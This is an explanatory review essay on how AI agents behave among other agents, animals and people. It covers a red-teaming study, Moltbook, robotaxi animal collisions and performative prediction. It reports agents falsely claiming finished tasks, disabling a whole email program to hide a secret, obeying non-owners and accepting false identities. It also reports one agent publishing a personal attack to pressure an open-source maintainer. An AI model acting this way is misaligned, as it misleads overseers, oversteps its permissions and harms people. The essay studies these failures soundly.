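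The study describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and accepted false identities. They wasted resources in loops nobody had asked for, and passed unsafe practices on to one another. Several reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

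Obeying whoever is typing makes sense in a private conversation with one user, who is nearly always the person the agent works for. In a group chat, the same habit can lead the agent to obey the wrong person, because an instruction may come from a colleague, a stranger or another agent, and the name on a message doesn't prove who sent it.

Contact between agents was not always harmful. The study also records attempts that failed. In one, agents coordinated over a suspicious request. In others, an agent refused to help with a forged email or resisted manipulation.

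The agents showed little initiative. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that kept fighting for hours over the shared program. An agent's initiative evidently depends on its task and the software around it as well as on its model.

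*Agents of Chaos* gave its agents different owners, memories and personalities, which Anthropic's experiments mostly lacked. But the four agents running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 shared one Discord server and the two Claude agents shared another, so most of its findings about conversations between agents still concern agents with the same model.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents that people were meant only to watch. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity, and screenshots of these posts spread worldwide. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

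The forum seemed to offer researchers a huge number of agents with different owners, which a laboratory can't. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the forum has over two million registered agents and "no human users in the interaction loop".

There was good reason to doubt this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

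Li tried to estimate how much of the activity people directed. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, which can wake an agent at fixed intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

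$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.30. Li collected 226,938 posts over fourteen days and calculated the CoV for the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

| Timing of posts | CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
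|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Irregular | Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The site accidentally went offline for about 44 hours, and every owner then had to reconnect their agents by hand. If agents with irregular timing have attentive owners, they should return first. They did, making up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% in the overall figure that Li uses for this comparison.

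This supports the idea that people were watching the irregular agents, but not that people wrote or requested each post. Irregular timing can also come from software failures. Shapira and colleagues used the same software that February and found that its scheduled tasks often failed to run. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, since an owner can tell an agent what to say and let it post on schedule. Li expected promotional language and other signs of human direction to go with irregular timing, but found no significant association. He takes this as evidence that timing and these signs capture different kinds of influence, though it could equally mean that one of them is a poor measure.

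The percentages are therefore rough, and they cover only about 18% of the 55,932 agents in the data. Li's finding about the famous posts is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on an exact percentage. He traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the site, and one was unclear. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments until the site intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%.

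The remaining activity was not very social. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents returned each other's attention far less often than people do on social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise describes agents reacting in parallel more than holding sustained conversations. Attention was also very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis of Moltbook by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

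*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found some familiar social behaviour. Agents posted more after a post received many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and drifted from the personalities described in their profiles. Hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, but agents rarely escalated quarrels and tended to drop out of them.

These patterns are hard to interpret without knowing whether the agents or their owners were responsible for them. An agent might post more after a success because its model responds to approval, or because its owner was pleased and told it to write another post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more careful than most of this research, and warns that the site's novelty and speed raise doubts about what its data measure.

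### Why the studies disagree about conflict

Conflicts between agents escalated in Anthropic's experiment, but agents on Moltbook mostly left them. These findings are compatible, because an agent loses nothing by leaving an argument on a forum, whereas an agent that stopped working on the shared program would have failed its user. The difference might also come from the models, the length of the encounter or the people behind the accounts, and Moltbook's records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

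In a sandbox, researchers could give agents the same conflict and change only whether they were free to leave. Anthropic did something similar by changing the model and keeping the task the same over 120 runs, so the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 very probably comes from the models and not from luck. But a sandbox contains only the conflicts that researchers put there, so more runs would not help estimate how many such conflicts arise in ordinary offices.

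Red-teaming can find problems that nobody thought to put in a sandbox. As Shapira and colleagues say, a single concrete example is often enough to prove that a weakness exists. That holds even though the twenty researchers were far more determined than ordinary colleagues, but their determination does mean that eleven cases in two weeks can't be treated as a failure rate. The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones, because an agent that resists one attempt may give in to the next.

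Only records from actual use can show how often agents get into trouble when no researcher is provoking them. Those records must include uneventful encounters, since most incidents become known because they are dramatic. Anthropic (2026) cites one in which an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reconsider. No experimenter had arranged that dispute, so it shows that an agent in public use can attack someone who blocks its task. The Moltbook case, though, is a reason to ask what the agent's owner had told it to do.

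## What happens when agents meet animals?

Agents that share a workplace can send one another messages, but a robotaxi can't explain anything to a cat, and the cat doesn't know traffic rules. Animal behavior is also hard to reproduce in training, because copies of the agent don't behave like animals and driving logs contain few near misses with them.

*Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviews encounters between animals and self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and robotic mowers. Experts interviewed for the paper stressed how much species differ. Kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries (large flightless birds) tend to follow set paths. A trained guide dog behaves differently from a loose pet. Dogs also respond to ultrasound, so a machine that seems quiet to its designers may be loud to a dog. Because animals vary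 this much, an agent that copes well with dogs may still do badly with deer.

Design rules tend to ignore these differences. The safety standard for personal care robots, EN ISO 13482:2014, treats both animals and passing pedestrians as generic "safety-related objects". This is adequate for stationary objects such as lamp posts, but a dog may freeze, flee or attack because of how the robot moved.

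### What people have seen and filmed

Tran and colleagues drew on 45 articles, 39 YouTube videos, 11 Reddit discussions and interviews with eight experts. Only nine of the articles reported empirical studies of animals and these machines, while the other 36 discussed animals in general terms or just mentioned them. The review sorts the evidence into five areas of concern.

| Area of concern | Observed example | Source of the example |
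|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | Teslas in self-driving mode hit stationary deer at night | Two videos |
| Behavioural effects | Dogs barked at delivery robots, backed away or froze | Videos |
| Accessibility | Guide dogs and robots blocked a pavement because neither gave way | Interviews with visually impaired people |
| Ethics and regulations | A dog rode alone in a Tesla, and a bystander asked if this was legal | One video |
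| Urban disturbance | A robot made dogs nervous, which disturbed a quiet residential morning | A design study |

Posted videos, like publicised incidents, are a poor guide to how often something happens. People post videos of a car swerving around a bear or hitting a deer, but rarely of one passing dogs without incident. Fifteen of the videos showed road vehicles, and successful detections outnumbered failures, but that ratio depends on what people chose to post. The sample excluded company promotions and staged tests, which removes one source of bias but doesn't correct for uploaders' choices. The search was in English and found nothing from Asia.

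A survey avoids part of the problem because it also counts the dogs that did nothing notable. Tran and colleagues cite one by Väätäjä and colleagues (2023), who asked 212 dog owners about encounters with grocery delivery robots. On first meeting a robot, 61% of the dogs were neutral, 8% avoided it and 9% reacted aggressively. Many of the dogs that reacted badly did not get used to the robots. These are owners' reports, and owners with a dramatic story may have been more likely to respond, but the reactions were much calmer than in the videos, where most of the dogs barked, retreated or froze.

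### Why robotaxis hit dogs and cats

The best records of individual collisions come from the companies. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires them to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The website Platform Aeronaut republishes the reports. The eight reports below all involve Waymo cars driving themselves, one with a test driver on board.

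| Place and date | Time | Reported speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 9:14 am | 20 mph | Domestic animal came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
| Austin, September 2025 | 11:34 pm | 26 mph | Apparent cat came out from behind a parked vehicle |
| Austin, September 2025 | 2:45 am | 16 mph | Domestic animal came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
| San Francisco, November 2025 | 8:17 pm | 20 mph | Car hit a domestic animal in its lane |
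| Del Valle, Texas, January 2026 | 3:02 am | 49 mph | Raccoon ran into the lane; car slowed |
| Burlingame, California, May 2026 | 1:03 am | 48 mph | Deer ran into the lane |
| Los Angeles, May 2026 | 1:15 pm | 28 mph | Domestic animal ran from the kerb; car slowed |
| San Francisco, June 2026 | 11:18 pm | 16 mph | Dog came out between parked cars; car slowed and steered left |

A car may hit an animal because it failed to detect it, because it detected the animal but misjudged where it would go, or because the animal appeared too close for any car to stop. The distance a car needs to stop is

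$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes and $a$ is how hard it brakes. With a delay of half a second and hard braking on a dry road (about 7 metres per second squared), a car needs about 7 metres at 16 mph, 17 metres at 28 mph and 44 metres at 48 mph. These are illustrative values, not Waymo's own.

The cars may not have had enough time to stop. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), the San Francisco car slowed and steered away from the dog, so it had clearly detected the animal. If the dog stepped out five metres ahead, even a car with perfect software could not have stopped in time. Parked vehicles may also have hidden the animals in Phoenix and Austin. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10957* describes the Phoenix case. Its *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes the apparent cat in Austin, and another Platform Aeronaut report describes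 the second animal there. Neither Austin report mentions any slowing.

A car may detect an animal in time but fail to predict its movement. The Los Angeles animal in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15002* (2026) ran out from the kerb in daylight. If the car's sensors could already see it on the pavement, the car had more time but did not expect it to run. If something blocked the view, the car again had too little time. The report gives neither the distance nor the moment of detection. The same uncertainty applies to the raccoon, for which the car slowed according to Platform Aeronaut, and to the deer in Platform Aeronaut's Burlingame report. Tran and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which a Waymo car detected a small dog but still killed it. A company spokesperson said the dog's path made it hard to avoid. The safety driver did not brake either, which is weak evidence that a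 person would have done no better.

**Failure to detect.** The videos of Teslas hitting stationary deer are the best candidates for this failure, because a car doesn't have to predict the path of an animal that isn't moving. Among the Waymo reports, Platform Aeronaut's November 2025 report comes closest, since it places the animal in the car's lane and mentions no attempt to slow or steer. But the company writes these accounts, and leaving out braking doesn't prove that the car failed to detect the animal. The place and date fit an incident described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, in which a Waymo hit a small unleashed dog weeks after another Waymo had killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish news article, reports Waymo's explanation that the animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles,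 and notes that people disagree about whether a human driver could have saved them.

A car could also detect a cat and do little about it because its designers gave cats low priority. Braking hard for a small animal can endanger people if another car is close behind. Germany's ethics code for automated driving permits harm to animals when this prevents injury to people, but it doesn't settle what a car should do when the danger to people is slight. None of the eight reports describes what priority the car gave the animal. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the car's logs of when its sensors could first detect the animal, when the software recognised it, where the software predicted it would go and when the brakes came on.

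### How many animals?

NHTSA's official figure combines collisions with animals and collisions with people. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers the crashes that companies reported from July 2021 to June 2025. Of 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, 21 were forward impacts with a "pedestrian / animal", and 15 of those 21 involved vehicles with no safety driver. Anywhere from none to all of the 21 could have involved animals. Seven of the eight collisions in the table happened after that period, so the official reports since then include at least seven animal collisions.

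The regulator could easily publish a better count, because the reports have a field for what the vehicle hit, with "animal" as an option. The injury field is less helpful, because in the two 2026 reports on domestic animals it reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported", although both narratives record that the animal was hurt.

The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog*, apparently from late 2025, counts at least 14 animal collisions and five deaths since mid-2021. The group, which campaigns for legal protection for animals, attributes the figures to public data but does not list the cases. Its total is plausible but unofficial, and it is unclear whether the deaths include animals in crashes that a Waymo did not cause. In one January crash in San Francisco, a person and a domestic animal died when at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo collided. The Waymo was not responsible, according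 to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

### Are robotaxis safer for animals than human drivers?

In July 2026, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announced that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The underlying study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 64 relevant crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. People had 4.06 per million, and

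$$1-\frac{1.28}{4.06}\approx0.68$$

This is good evidence about crashes in general, and it agrees with earlier studies that used other methods, but we can't use it to answer the question for animals, mainly because of how the researchers made the comparison fair. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report quite serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which removed 78% of the 736 crashes they assessed across all companies. A driver who hits a cat and finds no damage to the car will rarely call the police, so the filter probably removes most collisions with small animals. Such collisions would also be missing from the police records used to calculate the human rate.

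The study's breakdown of crash types has no category for animals, and the average may hide differences between types of road user. With cyclists, Waymo's crash rate was 19% higher than people's, although this is based on only three crashes and the true figure could be far lower or higher. The study also excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers doesn't provide the missing data on animals, because it concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

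A fair comparison would count all the animals hit per mile by Waymo's cars and by human drivers, on the same streets and at the same hours. Cameras in ordinary taxis could supply the human count. Teoh and colleagues mention studies that record everyday driving in this way as an alternative to police data. The hours matter because 41% of Waymo's crashes in the study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, and nobody has published the mileage needed to turn those shares into rates. Engineers would also want to know collisions per animal encountered, because a car that drives all night past parked cars may meet more cats than a commuter.

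The lack of any figure for human drivers is a bigger problem than Waymo's small number of collisions. If the advocacy group's count of 14 were correct, the underlying average could be anywhere from about 8 to 23, which would still be precise enough to reveal a large difference from human drivers.

### Hedgehogs and guide dogs

In a controlled experiment described by Tran and colleagues, Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) ran 18 robotic lawnmowers into dead hedgehogs. Many of the mowers failed to detect the animals and badly damaged them, especially small and young ones. Because dead hedgehogs don't move, the experiment tested detection separately from the prediction of movement, which the robotaxi reports can't do. It doesn't show how many live hedgehogs would get out of the way, or how often mowers and hedgehogs meet in real gardens.

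The evidence on guide dogs comes mostly from interviews. Bhat and Zhao (2022) spoke to 17 people with visual impairments about mobile robots, and some described stalemates in which neither the dog nor a delivery robot would yield. This resembles the two Waymo cars blocking each other in a narrow passage, except that the person who has to resolve the stalemate may not be able to see what is in the way. In another study that Tran and colleagues cite, people reported that the robots' unpredictable movements and unfamiliar sounds made guide dogs hesitate or lead them the wrong way. Guide-dog handlers in a third study said their dogs struggled to judge the speed and direction of quiet electric vehicles. Nobody appears to have measured how often guide dogs and robots pass each other without trouble.

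### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Detection has had the most testing. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kunming Li and colleagues of a field-validated system for spotting threatened wildlife on and beside roads. Volvo has used radar and machine learning to detect large animals, and Mercedes has fitted infrared cameras to some vehicles for the same purpose. Their review gives no figures on whether either carmaker's system has reduced collisions with these animals, which can also injure the people in the car.

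According to the Los Angeles Times, Tesla recently extended its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Elon Musk said it could not yet run later because some pets are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Five of the eight Waymo collisions in the table happened between 11 pm and 5 am, so stopping at 11 would have prevented them. But the eight are not a random sample, and stopping at 11 also takes away late-night rides.

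Musk has also promoted a software update to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night, and has called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). Tesla competes with Waymo, and neither company has published collision rates that would allow a comparison. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser light and generally works better in the dark than the cameras Tesla relies on. But lidar can't detect a cat behind a parked van, so better night vision would not prevent every collision of the kind in the table.

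Other remedies are still only proposals, including lights or sounds that keep birds away from drones, a "wildlife priority mode" for cars, and training guide dogs to recognise a driverless car they are meant to board. The No Kill Advocacy Center wants a law that would require automated cars to brake for cats and other small animals. Such a law would address software that gives these animals low priority, but it would not help when a car has too little time to stop.

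Any of these measures could fail if its designers misunderstand the species. A researcher on one team told Tran and colleagues that the team had used thermal as well as ordinary cameras to detect cassowaries, and only later found out that the birds aren't active at night.

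## How does an agent's deployment change those around it?

Endogenous shift occurs when people change their behavior in response to a deployed agent. Suppose a developer built a copy of today's city in which every driver and pedestrian behaved exactly as they do now. The copy would still go out of date once robotaxis were on the road, because people can read about the cars, try them out and tell one another what they learned, and they would respond accordingly. Some people treat a machine partner differently from a human one as soon as they encounter it, but endogenous shift continues after that, as they learn how a particular agent behaves.

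### The gap between old data and new responses

Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that situation $s$ turns into situation $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. Ordinary training treats these probabilities as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues point out that once a company releases an agent with policy $\pi$, others observe it and adjust, so the probabilities come to depend on the policy:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)\neq P(s'\mid s,a)$$

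The laws of physics are the same as before, but the driver behind now expects the car to brake early. The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting difference in performance,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

where the first term uses historical data and the second uses the world as it becomes after others respond. In practice, a developer who sees such a gap can't assume that anyone responded, since a changed mix of customers lowers performance too.

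Trivedi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that exploiting past regularities is self-undermining, because the more an agent exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason those others have to change it. Formally, a policy is self-undermining if the adjustment that most improves its training score makes its deployment score worse.

A hypothetical purchasing agent shows how a self-undermining policy differs from an ordinary gap between training and deployment. In old records, each extra pound of discount the agent demands saves its company a pound, because the recorded list prices can't change. In deployment, suppliers anticipate the demands and raise their list prices by 60p for each pound. This creates a gap, since the agent now saves only 40p per pound, but pushing harder still saves money. If suppliers also start to drop the company as a customer, and their total response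 costs it £1.20 for each pound demanded, pushing harder loses 20p per pound, and only then is the policy self-undermining.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that the property follows under certain conditions, by splitting the effect of a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ into two parts:

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{others stay the same}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{others respond}}$$

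Here $\pi_j$ is the policy of another actor $j$. For the purchasing agent, the first part is £1 and the second is −60p or −£1.20. The proof assumes that others' responses hurt the agent by more than the direct gain, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. We need measurements to find out whether real responses are that large and whether they grow as agents become more capable.

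### People, institutions and algorithms

Trivedi and colleagues describe three channels of response to an agent's deployment. The first is people's behaviour. For example, writers who use predictive text choose less varied words, and a system later trained on their writing learns partly from its own suggestions.

Institutions respond more slowly, but their new rules can last for years. Universities responded to plagiarism detectors by revising their honour codes and requiring students to submit essays through the software. They are now changing their policies again because of AI writing tools.

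The third channel is other algorithms. Automated devices on an electricity grid may all switch on when power is cheap and off when the price jumps, which makes demand swing more widely. The language-model sellers that matched one another's prices are another example.

Not all of the paper's examples support its stronger claim. It cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, and treats this as a sign of the self-undermining property. Weaker maps may be bad for the users, but the property, as the paper defines it, requires the system's performance to fall. The navigation system works just as well for someone who has forgotten the way, and that person may use it more.

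### Retraining on people who have seen the prediction

The usual remedy for outdated data is to collect new data and retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this works for performative predictions, which influence what they predict. For example, if a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely.

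A hypothetical website publishes an estimate of the average asking price for a second-hand bicycle lamp. Sellers look at the estimate before setting their prices, and the average price they ask is £10 plus half the estimate. Before the site opens, the average is £10, so the first estimate is £10. Sellers then ask for an average of £10 + £5 = £15. The site retrains and publishes £15, and the average rises to £17.50. Each round halves the remaining distance to £20, where the estimate and the average agree, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

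If sellers respond with a factor $b$ instead of one half, each new estimate is $10+b$ times the old one.

| Response factor $b$ | First four estimates | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.67 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 forever |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Rises faster and faster |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |

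Retraining settles only if the response is smaller than the change that caused it. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that people's behaviour can shift per unit of change in the model. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe how sharply the measure of error curves. For squared error the ratio is 1, as in the table.

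People may also respond all at once. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed (1) or clear (0). If the prediction is at least one half, everyone avoids the road and it is clear. If the prediction is lower, everyone takes the road and it jams. When the app is retrained each day, its predictions alternate between 1 and 0 and are always wrong. No prediction is stable in this example, which Perdomo and colleagues give without the road. The app does best by always predicting one half, which is off by 0.5 each day instead of 1.

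A prediction is stable if retraining would not change it. The best prediction is the one with the lowest error once people have responded to it. For the lamps, £20 is both stable and best, provided that the estimate moves every seller's price equally. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

The bank example shows how they differ, using the biased-coin formula from Perdomo and colleagues' paper. If the bank treated everyone alike, half of the applicants would each have a 70% chance of default and the other half a 30% chance. Each percentage point that the bank moves a predicted risk away from 50% moves the true risk 0.2 points in the same direction.

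| | Predicted risks | Risks after people respond | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable prediction | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Best prediction | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The "best" prediction exaggerates how likely or unlikely each group is to default. This pushes each group's outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. The prediction is best only for the forecaster's error score, because it causes more of the riskier group to default. Similarly, the site's estimate in the lamp market becomes perfectly accurate, but buyers end up paying twice the original price.

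Perdomo and colleagues show that when responses to a model are weak, the stable and best models are close together for a suitable measure of error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can otherwise be far apart, and they give methods for seeking the best model directly.

All of this assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, however long they have known it. That may be reasonable for a model that estimates prices, but it is less so for a self-driving car that pedestrians are still getting used to.

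### Stepping out in front of a cautious car

In 2016 the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted how pedestrians would respond to self-driving cars. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, he modelled crossing the road as a game of Chicken, in which the worst outcome occurs if neither side gives way. In the model, the pedestrian waited for a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car. Millard-Ball explained that "the pedestrian knows that the autonomous vehicle will not be drunk or distracted".

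As a made-up example, suppose a pedestrian saves 10 seconds by stepping out in front of a car and would give up a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid being hit. If one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, the expected loss from stepping out is 100 seconds, so it is better to wait. If only one automated car in a million fails to stop, the expected loss is one second, so it is better to go. The automated car's safety therefore gives pedestrians a reason to step out in front of it, and if they all do, it hardly moves.

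Surveys and driving studies partly support the idea that people behave differently around automated agents. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey of 493 people in Australia, who reported a greater intention to cross in risky situations when the approaching vehicle was automated than when a human was driving. Their actual behaviour may differ from these stated intentions.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was automated. The experimenters concluded that the drivers were exploiting the automated car's defensive style. Records from Waymo's cars also show people following automated cars more closely than they follow human-driven cars.

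Drivers who follow an automated car closely are not necessarily exploiting it. The car may brake more smoothly, so a shorter distance feels safe. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports research in which drivers behind automated cars kept shorter gaps but drove more steadily and had more time before a possible collision. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* cites a study that found less steady driving, so it is unclear whether people drive more or less steadily behind automated cars.

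Some of the disagreement may come from what drivers have heard about the car. *In the driver's mind* (2024) notes that in two studies where drivers accepted shorter gaps at junctions, the researchers had told them how the automated car would behave. Studies where drivers were told nothing found no significant difference, and the paper's own experiment on overtaking found none either. The effect could still be real, because the public will hear about these cars too. But these results suggest that a short trial with uninformed people will miss much of the response, which develops as people gain experience with the cars or hear news about them.

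In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a remedy, a small passenger vehicle that did not always yield. It chose at random between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but there was always some chance that it would not. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded moments of conflict. This is a poor measure of how assertive people are, because the experimenter kept the contests close by starting the car nearer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the car won. It is more informative that their behaviour fitted a model in which a clash was only as bad as losing about 3 seconds, so they can't have been very afraid of it. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could stop it at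 any moment. He did so three times, and each time the pedestrian admitted to having tested him on purpose. Within a single session, people had worked out who or what would protect them and acted on it.

None of these studies followed a city's pedestrians for years, and robotaxis may not be as timid as Millard-Ball assumed. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a columnist who, in one week, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving on while he was using a marked crossing in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that the company wants its cars to be somewhat assertive so that they blend in and are easier to predict. A pedestrian who learned to rely on an earlier, gentler version could therefore misjudge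 the current one.

City planners could also change the setting. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball suggests they might fence off pavements and punish jaywalking to keep traffic moving, or give more streets to pedestrians. An agent trained for one kind of city would be poorly prepared for the other.

### Doctors who work with AI

Users can change without trying to exploit anything. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors do without the tool once they are used to it.

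*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI, some in the three months before an AI tool was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the margin of error, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

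The study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so changes in the patients or the season could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a later Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish study used a different measure, so the results in the table are comparable only within each row.

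| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, in the period when they also used it | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they have the tool for other patients and recover once it is gone, which would reconcile the two studies. But there could also be a lasting loss, since the margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

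Learning with AI may even help doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with computer-aided detection got better results in later colonoscopies. The sample was very small, and the doctors may have differed in other ways.

None of these studies shows the AI tool itself getting worse. But if doctors lost skill and no longer caught what the tool missed, doctor and tool together would perform worse. The loss of skill could also make later versions of the tool worse if they were trained on the judgments of doctors who had simply accepted its suggestions. A hospital could check for the first problem by measuring whether doctors still find growths that the tool fails to mark.

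### Can regular retraining keep pace?

Trivedi and colleagues describe that second loop in one of their two opening scenarios, in which radiologists lose their skills while an AI learns from their approvals. In the other, set in 2027, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings and restaurants respond by overbooking, until restaurants that are officially full have empty tables. Both scenarios are invented, so they illustrate how such a failure could happen but provide no evidence of how likely it is.

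Trivedi and colleagues respond to critics who say that current AI has caused no catastrophe of this kind. They argue that milder cases already exist, such as recommendation systems that increase polarisation and trading programs that contributed to a sudden market crash, and that by the time the harm is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change. The risk of entrenchment is a good reason to study responses early, especially those that would be hard to reverse, but it doesn't show whether a given response will be large.

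The change an agent causes in those around it may often be small, slow or useful. Insurers that set premiums from monitored driving give people a reason to drive more carefully, which is partly the purpose. Trivedi and colleagues note that a company can change an AI system in days, while people and institutions take months or years to change. Developers should therefore find it easier to keep an agent up to date with people by retraining it, though other companies' algorithms can change just as fast.

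The lamp website also shows how quickly retraining can work. Its first estimate was out by £5 after sellers responded, its second by £2.50 and its third by £1.25. But each version had to be in use before anyone could measure the response. That is tolerable when the error is a few pounds on the price of a lamp, but a car's developer can't wait for collisions to get the next batch of data. If responses are strong enough, there may also be several stable outcomes, some much worse than others. Retraining can lead a market to one of the worse outcomes, and it includes no search for a better one.

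A developer might instead predict the responses and train for them in advance. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this can work in general: nobody has data on a world that contains the new system, people may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to model. They also argue that even a perfect forecast would not give a company the right to settle matters that the people affected should be able to contest.

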